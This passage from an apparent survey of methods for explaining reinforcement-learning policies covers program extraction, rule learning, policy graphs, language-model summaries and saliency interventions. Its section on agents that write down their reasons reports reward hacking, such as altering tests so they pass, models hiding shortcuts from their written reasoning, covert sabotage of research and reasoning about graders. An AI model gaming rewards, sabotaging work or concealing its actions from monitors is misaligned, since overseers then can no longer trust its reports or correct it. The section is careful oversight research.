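### Describing a policy or replacing it

A program that seems to explain a network can behave differently from it. Verma and colleagues describe their aim as replacing the network with readable code. They select programs by reward, and if two have lap times within a second of each other, they keep the one with fewer conditions. The resulting program steers much more smoothly than the network. On the easier track, the standard deviation of its steering was 0.13, against 0.60 for the network. The program also finished all four tracks that neither had seen in training, while the network crashed on every one, so using the program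 to predict whether the network would finish would have given the wrong answer each time.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program did better on new tracks because it drove more slowly, not because it was a program. To test this, they retrained the networks with half the weight on forward speed. Thirteen of 30 learned to complete the easier training track, with an average lap of 1:17, and 76% and 69% of these finished the two new tracks paired with it. Only four of 15 learned the harder track, but all four finished both of its new tracks. Success in new conditions is therefore weak evidence that a program has captured the rule behind a network's behaviour.

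### DiPRL

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, learn a program from reward alone, with no network to imitate. Programs are hard to optimise because adding or deleting a branch changes behaviour abruptly. An earlier method, π-PRL, gets round this by training a weighted mixture of many programs:

π(a | s) = Σ P(z) π_z(a | s), summed over the programs z

Training adjusts the weights P(z) and the numbers inside the programs together. At the end, π-PRL keeps only the most probable program and trains it further. Performance collapses if the policy depended on the discarded programs.

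DiPRL removes them gradually during training. It penalises the entropy of the weights, H = −Σ P(z) log P(z), which is zero when one program has all the weight. The share of weight on the discarded programs can't exceed H, so when H is 0.05 the selected program has at least 95% of the weight. The table gives average rewards over three runs.

| Task | Neural network | VIPER tree | π-PRL mixture | π-PRL program | After further training | DiPRL |
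|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Mountain car | −98.6 | −97.1 | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| Running robot with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657 | −997 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL's programs nearly matched the network on DoorKey and beat it in both robot tasks, where the network did badly. In the maze, the mixture before extraction earned the most, at 363, while its most probable program earned −506. That program would be a natural summary of the mixture, so the gap is a reason for caution about global accounts.

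The DiPRL program for balancing a pole pushes left or right depending on how a weighted sum of four readings compares with zero, and it gets the maximum score. The language contains only if-else statements with conditions of this kind, so for tasks with a fixed list of actions its programs are oblique decision trees in another notation. Hu and colleagues list two limitations: the programs have no loops or memory, and they have not been tested with human readers.

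Even a one-line rule can be hard to put into words. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives a learned rule that adds up five weighted features to choose which job a factory should process next. According to the accompanying explanation, the rule favours the job with the most work remaining when many operations are available and their durations vary little. This covers only two of the five features. The other three have weights of about 0.8 each and may change the decision.

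### Program search with language models

Searching for programs in a language with loops is slow, because most random programs do nothing useful. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the first drafts of the programs. They worked in Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. Karel has instructions such as "move" and "turn left", tests such as "front is clear", and loops.

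GPT-4 receives a description of the grid and the task, writes a program in Python and converts it to Karel. On the Karel version of DoorKey, this produced valid programs 95% of the time, compared with 76% when GPT-4 wrote Karel directly. Hill climbing then improves the drafts by replacing random parts of a program, running the variants, and moving to one that earns a higher reward. The number of variants per step grows from 32 to 2,048, on the theory that a good draft needs only small repairs at first.

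In DoorKey, the robot has to find a key in one room before it can reach the goal in the next. GPT-4's draft had the correct two stages but navigated poorly and earned about half the reward. The search turned such drafts into programs that earned the full reward within about 500,000 program evaluations, while the earlier search methods had not done so after a million. GPT-4 couldn't make these repairs alone. When asked to revise its own programs over five rounds, it stopped improving them within the first two. Its drafts were much worse on some tasks, with a best return of 0.09 in the game Snake.

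Rajabpour and colleagues used a similar system, FunSearch, on a maze with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to explore. The program solved every test maze, including ones with 25 times the area of the training mazes. A neural network with memory scored about 0.1 on both sizes. The comparison isn't quite even, because the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. In robotics, *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) uses generated code to set a policy's structure, fits the policy's numbers to demonstrations, and guides revisions with an analysis of its runs.

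None of these systems examines an existing policy. An engineer could adapt the search by scoring each program on how often it matches her robot's actions instead of on its return. She would then have to watch for drafts that reflect how people usually solve the task. For example, a language model told about CoinRun would probably draft a program that goes to the coin. In the training levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, that program would almost perfectly match the agent that had learned to run right.

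### Rules about objects and relations

Logical rules can refer to objects without specifying their positions. One rule in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* amounts to "move in direction D if the path to the key leads in direction D". Because D is a variable, the rule covers every direction and every position of the key. The method queries a trained network in each state and builds an ordered list of such rules. The first rule that applies determines the action.

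A list of nine rules learned on an 8-by-8 key-and-door grid achieved a return of 0.988 on a 16-by-16 grid and 0.947 on a 6-by-6 grid. Decision trees that used absolute coordinates matched the rules on the 8-by-8 grid but scored zero on the other two. On control tasks where the observations don't describe objects, the rule lists had lower returns than ordinary decision trees.

The list is short partly because its terms perform much of the computation. The term for "the path to the key" runs a search around walls and locked doors each time the program uses it. If the network instead uses a heuristic that happens to produce the same moves in these rooms, the rules will wrongly describe it as planning a route.

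The method's final stage turns the program from a description of the network into a replacement for it. This stage adds, removes and reorders rules, and accepts an edit only if the return rises. In a version of the task with briefly trained networks, the edited program outperformed its network in all 15 runs. Many of the edits that raise the return concern states the network seldom visits, so they would barely change a score that weights agreement by visits. An engineer who wants to know what the network does would do better to keep the rule list from before this stage.

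### Learning rules from recorded behaviour

Inductive logic programming finds rules that account for a set of examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* applies it to recorded runs in three steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary of predicates, such as "there is a requested shelf to the north at distance 1", and translate every recorded state into it.
2. Turn each decision into an example: in this state, the rules should imply the action that the agent took and none of the others.
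3. Search for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

The study covers three tasks. In the first, a car crosses an intersection by slowing down, speeding up or holding its speed. In the second, two warehouse robots fetch requested shelves. In the third, two agents try to stay close to a target location and keep away an adversary that doesn't know which of two locations is the target.

The warehouse rules are easy to read. For example, one makes a robot load when it is carrying nothing and is right next to a requested shelf. The paper proposes four measures of such rules. In these measures, "overlap" means the number of items two sets share divided by the number that are in at least one of them.

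| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Activation rate | Of the times the agent took an action, the share in which the rules imply it |
| Feature coverage | The share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature |
| Syntactic distance | 1 minus the overlap between the conditions that two rule sets attach to an action |
| Semantic distance | 1 minus the overlap between the actions that two rule sets imply in the same state |

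Syntactic and semantic distance can differ greatly. "Charge below 20%" and "charge below 21%" have a syntactic distance of 1, because their conditions aren't identical, but a semantic distance of nearly 0.

In the warehouse, the activation rate of the complete rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules therefore failed to reproduce most of what the robots did, even though each one sounds sensible. Loading became far more predictable during training than moving and turning did. The rates fell in larger warehouses, although loading's stayed fairly high.

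The activation rate also ignores the times when a rule implies an action that the agent didn't take, so a rule that implied "go" in every state would score 100% for "go". Step 2 discourages such rules in the training examples, but the measure doesn't penalise them in a new warehouse.

The choice of predicates may explain some of the low scores. At the intersection, the rules captured speeding up and slowing down better than holding speed. The paper's explanation is that holding a low speed and holding a high speed are quite different decisions. But the predicates describe only positions, so no rule could include speed. Similarly, the warehouse robots act by turning and moving forward, but no predicate gives a robot's heading. If "north" is a compass direction, a rule can't distinguish a robot that faces the shelf from one that has to turn first.

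The measures did detect changes that were not visible in the return. In the third task, the semantic distance between agents kept changing after the return had levelled off, and the rules of the two cooperating agents differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. The paper suggests that each cooperating agent had learned to cover a different location. This is plausible, but the distance between two rule sets is a poor measure of the difference between two policies unless each rule set matches its policy well.

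### Graphs of abstract states

Programs and rules give the action in a state and leave readers to work out what happens next. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, put the sequence into the account itself. Their abstract policy graph has a node for each group of similar states and arrows that give the probability of moving from one group to another under the policy. Their algorithm needs a deterministic policy, its estimates of state values, features with two possible values, and a log of transitions:

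1. Discard any transition in which the current policy would have acted differently.
2. Group the remaining states by the policy's action.
3. In each group, measure how much each feature shifts the average value of a state.
4. Split a group in two on the feature with the largest effect, and repeat until every effect is below a threshold.
5. For each pair of groups, count what share of the transitions from the first lead to the second.

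The measure in step 3 is

importance = (v₀ − v₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

where v₀ and v₁ are the average values of the states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states. Only the first split uses the action. Later splits separate states with different expected returns, on the assumption that states of similar value have similar futures.

The warehouse robot's 1,000 states form three groups. States of the same kind have the same value, so none of them needs splitting. Suppose the log contains five waits at obstacles of four steps each and four trips to the charger of 20 steps each. In words, the graph is:

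- Go: after 99% of steps the robot keeps going. After 0.6% it stops, and after 0.4% it starts to charge.
- Stop: after 75% of steps it remains stopped, and after 25% it goes.
- Charge: after 95% of steps it continues, and after 5% it goes.

The graph has no arrow from "charge" to "stop". This means only that the robot met no obstacle on the way to the charger in this log.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented production task, in which an agent has to make some items before it can make others. With 15 items and 10% of the states as data, the graph correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With 80% of the states, it was correct 98.7% of the time. The graphs grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. However, these policies came from an exact planning method, so their values were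 correct. A trained network only estimates values, and the Amidar agents' estimates were always too high in unfamiliar states.

The features also limit this account. If the robot starts charging at 30% and the only battery feature is "below 20%", the "charge" group will contain states with both values of that feature, and the graph can't show where the threshold is. Step 3 looks at only one feature at a time. If a state is worth 10 when exactly one of two doors is open and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common, each door has an importance of zero, so the algorithm never separates the states worth 10 from those worth 0.

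### Paths that the agent never takes

The arrows assign the same transition probabilities to every state in a group. In the robot's graph, "stop" leads to "go" with probability 25%, which is the correct average. A reader following the arrows would conclude that a quarter of waits end after one step and that 10% last more than eight (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), but every wait in the log lasted exactly four steps.

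Merging can also join two real routes into a false one. Suppose a steerable version of the robot collects parcels from two bays. From bay A it turns left into a corridor, drives straight, and turns left to dock 1. From bay B it turns right into the same corridor, drives straight, and turns right to dock 2. The routes are equally long and equally common. In the corridor, the action and the value are the same for both parcels, so the algorithm puts all corridor states in one group.

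| Route | Share of trips from bay A in the log | Share according to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Bay A, corridor, dock 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Bay A, corridor, dock 2 | 0% | 50% |

The graph shows the robot taking half of bay A's parcels to the wrong dock, even though every arrow has the correct frequency. The mistake comes from chaining the arrows as if the next group of states depended only on the current one, an assumption Topin and Veloso acknowledge. In their tests, predictions of later actions were always right when the environment was deterministic, but became steadily less accurate with each further step when chance was involved.

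To catch such errors, the engineer can check every route of two or three arrows in the graph against the log and mark those that never occur. She can then split the group responsible, here by the parcel's destination if that is among her features. If it isn't, she can add the previous group as a feature, so that the graph keeps track of one earlier step.

### Grouping states by where the policy leads

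The strategic states method in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* uses the probability that the policy moves from one state to another to find the most likely path between every pair of states. It then groups states connected by likely paths, without using the action or the value. Within each group, it picks a few strategic states that lie on many of the paths leading out, while keeping them far apart. Readers can think of these as intermediate goals.

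In a game with four connected rooms and a goal in one corner, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. In the rooms next to the goal's room, the top-ranked door was the one that led there. When the same states were grouped by action, each group was scattered over the board. For the steering robot, the method would probably put each bay and its approach in one group, with the corridor entrance as the strategic state. That would show where the robot is heading but not when it turns or stops.

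In a user study with 32 valid responses, people saw explanations of two agents that play a small version of Pac-Man, one trained to eat food and one to hunt the ghost. They identified the agent significantly more often from strategic states than from a visual version of a VIPER tree. They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the trees. The task was to recognise an agent's aim, which suits strategic states because they display intermediate goals. The study didn't test whether people could predict individual moves.

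The groups depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the policy. The researchers chose the number of groups to make the result understandable to people, using four in the game with four rooms. For larger games, they included only states within six or eight moves of a starting point, so an intermediate goal further away can't appear.

A strategic state can also lie on routes the agent rarely takes. The method counts the most likely path between each pair of states once, regardless of how likely that path is or how often the agent starts there. Suppose the robot almost always leaves an aisle by the front exit, but its stochastic policy gives the back exit a small probability. If the back exit lies on the most likely paths to many parts of the warehouse, it can rank as a strategic state even though the robot seldom uses it. The paper mentions weighting paths by their likelihood as an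 alternative. The engineer can also list each strategic state with the share of recorded runs that pass through it.

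## Written summaries produced by language models

A language model can read a log of the agent's runs and write a page of prose describing the policy, whereas trees, programs and graphs leave readers to put the policy into words themselves. The page is easy to read, but its claims are less closely tied to the data. Each leaf in a tree is derived from the recorded decisions by a known procedure, while a sentence in the summary may come from the log, the prompt or the language model's general knowledge of how agents behave, and its wording doesn't show which.

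### How SySLLM writes a summary

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, developed a method for writing such summaries and tested it in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors, lava and moving obstacles. In the world called Unlock, for example, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door within 70 steps. The method has five steps:

1. Caption: a program with fixed rules turns each observation into text about the visible objects and where they are relative to the agent. It also turns each action into a phrase such as "turn left".
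2. Log: the agent completes 50 runs. For every step, the log contains the run number, the step number, both captions and the reward so far.
3. Prompt: the language model GPT-4 Turbo receives the log, a description of the task and a list of points to cover, such as recurring patterns, responses to obstacles and differences between runs.
4. Sample: the model writes ten summaries.
5. Choose: an embedding model converts each summary into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method averages the ten vectors to find their centre, ranks the summaries by their distance from it, and keeps the fifth closest.

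For summary Tᵢ with vector φ(Tᵢ), the distance in step 5 is

dᵢ = ‖ φ(Tᵢ) − c ‖, where c is the average of the ten vectors

Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth as a compromise, because summaries near the centre tend to be general and those further away contain more detail about particular situations.

This rule selects a typical summary, which may not be accurate, because step 5 doesn't compare the text with the log. If all ten summaries contain the same mistake, the chosen one will too. If only one mentions that the robot once failed to stop, the method will probably discard that summary. An engineer could make better use of the ten summaries by listing the claims on which they differ and checking those against the log.

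The 2026 version of *From Actions to Words* extends the method to logs that are too long for the language model to read at once. The extended method splits the log into parts, and the model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. The researchers needed this for Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft.

Frequencies can get lost between the two rounds. Suppose the engineer's language model summarises 50 warehouse runs in five batches of ten, and the robot brakes late in one run. In the second round, the model reads four reports of good braking and one of occasional late braking. The last report would be much the same if the robot had braked late in four runs of that batch.

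### The comparison with experts

To check the summaries, the researchers recruited six graduate students who had experience training such agents. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following almost the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and scored each comparison 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

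Recall is the average score of the experts' claims when compared with the generated summary. Precision is the average score of all the generated claims, for which each expert also judged the generated claims they had not made themselves. The table gives the 2026 results.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Unlock, narrow view | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.74 | 0.77 |
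| Gap in a lava field | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Crossing a walled grid | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Crafter, trained agent | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Crafter, random actions | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The paper describes hallucination (invented content) as minimal, but a precision of 0.84 allows for quite a lot of doubtful claims. The lost points could mean that 16% of the claims had no support, that 32% were only partly right, or a mix of the two. In a summary with 13 claims, an expert would therefore not fully accept two to four of them.

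All three experts rejected one claim about the agent in the walled grid, that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent receives its whole view at every step and has no action for checking anything, so the log could not have supported the claim.

Agreement with the experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The experts and the language model had the same description of the agent's goal and the same list of points to cover, so some overlap was likely whatever the agent did. An expert watching two minutes of video can see that a behaviour occurs but can hardly judge how often. The experts also differed in what they thought worth mentioning. For the wide-view Unlock agent, the same generated summary had a recall of 0.50 against one expert and 0.92 against another.

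The Crafter agent that picks every action uniformly at random has the highest precision in the table. The paper prints six claims from this agent's summary, including that its behaviour is predictable, that it often does nothing, and that it fails to learn from past failures. The agent's results are predictably poor, but its individual actions are as unpredictable as possible, and it chooses to do nothing no more often than any other action. None of the six claims is that the agent acts at random, which is its entire policy. The experts still accepted nearly everything in the summary, presumably because it matched what they had seen in the video.

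The paper also supports some claims with statistics. As evidence that the wide-view agent turns towards the nearest key or door, it cites a success rate of 93% and an average run of about 20 steps. An agent that swept the room in a fixed pattern might do as well. Counting how often the agent turns towards a visible key, and how often it turns away, would test the claim directly.

### What readers thought of the summaries

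In the user study, 192 people compared these texts with video summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects important and varied clips. Each video summary had 20 clips chosen from 300 runs. Participants first watched a two-minute video of an Unlock agent, then rated a text summary and a video summary of the agent. Most participants (75.5%) judged the text to be the better summary. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference, the average answer was 5.97, in favour of the text.

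A second task tested whether the summaries helped. Participants saw summaries of three agents, either all text or all video, and matched each summary to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the narrow-view agent, however, participants who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers.

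The rating task probably favoured text. Participants had just watched one video of the agent, so a second video could add little, and one of the eight statements they rated was about insights that were not apparent from the first video.

One participant commented that they were pleased the text explained why the agent sometimes turned at odd places. Another said they had learned about the "code" the agent was using, such as a maze strategy of always turning right at a wall. But the log contains only observations, actions and rewards, so it can show that an agent often turns right at walls but not why. Nobody had programmed such a rule into the agent, whose policy is a neural network.

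### What the captions leave out

The language model receives only captions of the states, so the summary can't mention anything the captioning program omits. If the warehouse robot stops because it recognises the aisle, but the captions describe only the battery and nearby objects such as pallets, the summary will wrongly attribute the stops to the pallets, even though every caption is true.

Captions can also be too coarse, like the "below 20%" feature in the policy graph. If the robot starts charging at 30%, a language model might describe its behavior as cautious or inconsistent, although the robot follows a simple threshold.

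The log also lacks the policy's action probabilities, so a stochastic policy that chose "stop" with probability 0.51 leaves the same entry as one that chose it with probability 0.99.

Captions are fairly easy to write for a grid world, where a program can look up the position of every object. For agents with cameras, Admoni and colleagues suggest using object detectors or vision-language models, which describe images in words. These tools can add mistakes, such as detecting a pallet that isn't there.

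As with the object lists for trees, if two steps have identical captions but different actions, the captions have left out something that affects the action, provided that the policy is deterministic and responds only to the current state. The captions may still be incomplete even if the engineer finds no such pairs, because the aisle and the pallets usually occur together.

### How the language model fills gaps

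Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how sensible agents behave, and they can use it to fill gaps in the log. In the warehouse log, the robot never has a low battery and a close obstacle at the same time. A language model might still write that the robot stops for obstacles even when its battery is low. A well-designed robot would do that, but there is no evidence that this one does.

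The full sample summary that Admoni and colleagues print, for the wide-view Unlock agent, contains several statements that don't fit the set-up:

- It describes 70 episodes, but the log had 50. The number probably comes from the 70-step limit in the prompt.
- It reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck. The agent failed in 7% of a larger set of 500 runs. At that rate, 50 runs would have less than a 3% chance of containing no failure.
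- It concludes that the agent has a limited range of vision and recommends extending it. The agent could see every cell in front of it.

The third mistake may have come from the prompt, which included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a warning that the agent might not see the whole grid. The summary of the narrow-view agent contains nearly the same claim, that its immediate field of vision heavily influences its decisions. The researchers built these two agents to differ in how far they could see, but a reader of the two sentences would conclude that they were alike.

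Leading questions are hard to avoid when prompting for a summary. Early prompts that only asked for a description of the agent's behaviour produced generic text, so the researchers added a list of points to cover. This made the summaries more specific, but a model that has to comment on a point will usually produce something about it.

To measure the effect, the engineer can give the language model the same prompt with a random agent's log, or with no log, and ask for a summary in the same format as a control. Any claim that also appears in the control summary is not evidence about her robot until she has checked it separately.

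### "Always", "usually" and "never"

When a written summary replaces counts with words such as "never", readers can't tell how many cases it covers. By the 3/n bound, a behaviour absent from 50 runs could still occur in up to about 6% of runs, so a summary based on those runs can't strictly support "never".

Most claims apply only under some condition, so only runs in which that condition arose count as evidence. For example, only runs in which the robot encountered an obstacle can support the claim "The robot always stops for obstacles." If the robot's 20 recorded stops come from five encounters in five separate runs, the claim rests on five cases. For so few cases, the table uses the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), instead of the approximation 3/n.

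| Cases without an exception | Exceptions could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 45.1% |

The data from five encounters are compatible with a robot that drives on almost half the time. The Crafter summaries have the same weakness, because each is based on five runs. The summary of the trained agent describes its episodes as highly consistent, with low variance.

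Saying that the robot "usually" takes the shorter route is no safer. If it does so in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 46% to 88%, so the true rate may be below half.

The remedy is to put the count next to the claim, as in "When an obstacle was close, the robot stopped (5 of 5 encounters)." The engineer, or a language model under her supervision, can turn each sentence into a search of the raw log. To do this, she has to define terms such as "close", and she will find claims that no search could confirm, such as "good spatial awareness" in the sample summary. She should replace that phrase with something she can count or delete it.

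Admoni and colleagues suggest illustrating each pattern with clips from the log, so readers can see what the text refers to. This would make it harder for the language model to invent a pattern outright. However, a clip proves only that something happened once, so the text would still need to include a count of how often the pattern occurred.

### Agents that write down their reasons

Some agents are themselves language models that write code, search the web or operate other software, and they often write out their reasoning before they act. Their transcripts are already text, so an engineer studying one needs no captioning program. The transcripts also seem to include an explanation of every decision. The engineer could count the stated reasons in thousands of transcripts and present the totals as a description of the policy.

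The totals would describe what the agent writes about its decisions. They would describe its policy only if the written reasons are the real ones and the agent mentions them about equally often in all the conditions being compared. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) concludes that reasoning models don't always meet the first requirement, which researchers call faithfulness.

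A training run at Google shows what can go wrong with the second. It involved reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A program might, for instance, recognise the test cases and print the expected answers. As Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

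- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions
- the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who had counted the stated reasons would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. For a rough estimate of the error, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number rose in line with the suspicious features in its solutions.

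| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 | about four times as many |
| Total | 100 | 126 | +26% |

Even a careful count of the shortcuts the model admitted to would have shown a slight improvement. A count of hacking terms is even less reliable, because the terms can also appear when a model considers and rejects a shortcut, and because a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words.

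An engineer can correct her count if she knows what share of shortcuts goes unmentioned:

total = number mentioned / (1 − share not mentioned)

Dividing by the final share gives 80.1 / 0.636 = 126, the correct total. Dividing by the share from the start of training gives 80.1 / 0.888 = 90, and she would again report an improvement. She therefore has to remeasure the share after any further training by examining a sample of solutions without relying on the reasoning.

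Google also examined a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Most shortcuts were still mentioned at the end, so the reasoning remained a good place to find examples, though a poor basis for estimating how common they were.

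A model's reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty is aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces earlier experiments on reward hacking with open models. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a common part of training that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before that training. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. A plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text but left the reward for cheating in place.

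### Summarising many transcripts

A language model that summarises an agent's transcripts may repeat the agent's stated reasons as fact. If a coding agent writes "I will fix the bug" and then changes the test so that it passes, the summary could describe the agent as fixing bugs. The engineer can reduce this risk by producing one summary from only the actions and their results and another from the full transcripts, then checking the transcripts where the two differ.

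Leaving out the reasons would lose useful information. A report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway, though both may take the same actions. For each behaviour it covers, such as covert sabotage of research that a model objects to, the report begins with the clearest transcript and then uses similar cases and frequency estimates to establish how often the behaviour recurs in different models. The researchers treat the written reasoning as one piece of evidence, along with what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs.

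The clearest transcript is useful for illustrating a behavior, but like the most important clip in a strategy summary, it is not a representative sample. Researchers have to estimate how often the behavior occurs from transcripts they did not choose for clarity.

Trends in stated reasons need particular care. OpenAI tracked metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the given scenario, such as how someone will grade its answer. This reasoning increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games, but OpenAI warns that it may not stay legible in the written reasoning as training continues. A later fall in the count could therefore mean that the model is thinking less about its graders or only that it is writing about them less.

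When a behaviour leaves evidence outside the reasoning, such as an altered test, the engineer can avoid this ambiguity by recording the action and the stated reason separately for each transcript. She then reports how often the agent altered a test and in what share of those cases its reasoning mentioned the change.

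## Testing general claims by changing the situation

The warehouse robot may stop because of its range sensor or because it recognises the aisle where pallets usually stand, and its log fits both explanations. An engineer with a simulator can test them by moving a pallet.

| Situation | In the log? | If it uses the range sensor | If it recognises the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual aisle, pallet close | yes | stop | stop |
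| Usual aisle, no pallet | no | go | stop |
| Other aisle, pallet close | no | stop | go |
| Other aisle, no pallet | yes | go | go |

The two explanations disagree only in the middle rows, so those are the situations to create. The test can also show that neither explanation is right. If the robot stops in both situations, either cue alone is enough to stop it. If it goes in both, it needs both cues to stop.

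### A template for claims

Researchers call a deliberate change like this an intervention. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argued that general claims drawn from saliency maps need such tests, and proposed a standard form for stating them:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

The main example comes from Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A ball that passes through a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, can destroy the top layers from behind. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular conclusion is that the agent aims at tunnels. In the template, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, resulting in paddle movements that send the ball towards it.

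Each part of the claim can now fail separately. The tunnel may not be salient in other positions, the network may respond to something other than the tunnel, or the ball may go there no more often than by chance. Some published claims can't fail in this way. One is that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against "misunderstood". A testable version would be that the agent shoots at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same place.

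### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues classify interventions by what they change.

| Kind | Pixels | State of the game | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | same | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | change | change | change | moving the player somewhere else |

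The name "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling, where it describes an attempt to change one thing that accidentally changes other relevant things too.

Most saliency methods that alter the image distort it, producing images the game would never show. The network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it responds to a real change in the game. Semantics-preserving interventions avoid this problem because they change the game's state and let the game render the new image.

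The same intervention can be of different kinds for different claims. Moving a pallet to another aisle preserves the concept "pallet close ahead", so it suits a claim about stopping. If the pallet also blocks the way to the charger, moving it is a fat-hand intervention for a claim about charging. An engineer should list what else her change affects and add a control that affects those things without changing the concept she is testing.

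### How often researchers tested their claims

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map for reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of these papers. All 46 claims treated salient areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

A test of a general claim can be simple, as these three examples show. In the first, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for air, so they ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In the second, they suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to its usual path. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. In the third, they inverted the formation of alien ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left and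 failed to clear them.

The survey describes practice up to 2019. Saulières's much later survey of the field still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every element of the game's state. They trained agents with one algorithm, A2C, and made three types of saliency map, based on gradients, blurred patches and masked whole objects.

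To test the Breakout claim, the researchers shifted the wall of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the gap. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. The pattern did not return when they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, or when they mirrored the bricks, either alone or together with the ball and paddle. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that tunnels had seemed to cause it because of where they appeared.

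This shows that a tunnel can be bright on the map even if the agent can't recognise tunnels in general. It doesn't refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. To test the aiming directly, an engineer could start many games with a gap on the left, and the same number from the same positions with the gap filled in. If the ball reaches the left-hand columns after 30% of paddle hits with the gap and 29% without it, the agent is hardly aiming at the gap, however bright it is on the map. If the figures are 60% and 29%, the agent is aiming at this gap, and the engineer can repeat the test with gaps elsewhere to see how general the behaviour is.

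### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues considered whether the agent used the score as a guide to the board when choosing its next move. They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, while saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern. The table gives the correlation between the differences in reward and in saliency from the original run.

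| Change to the displayed score | Masking objects | Blurring patches | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Falling steadily from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

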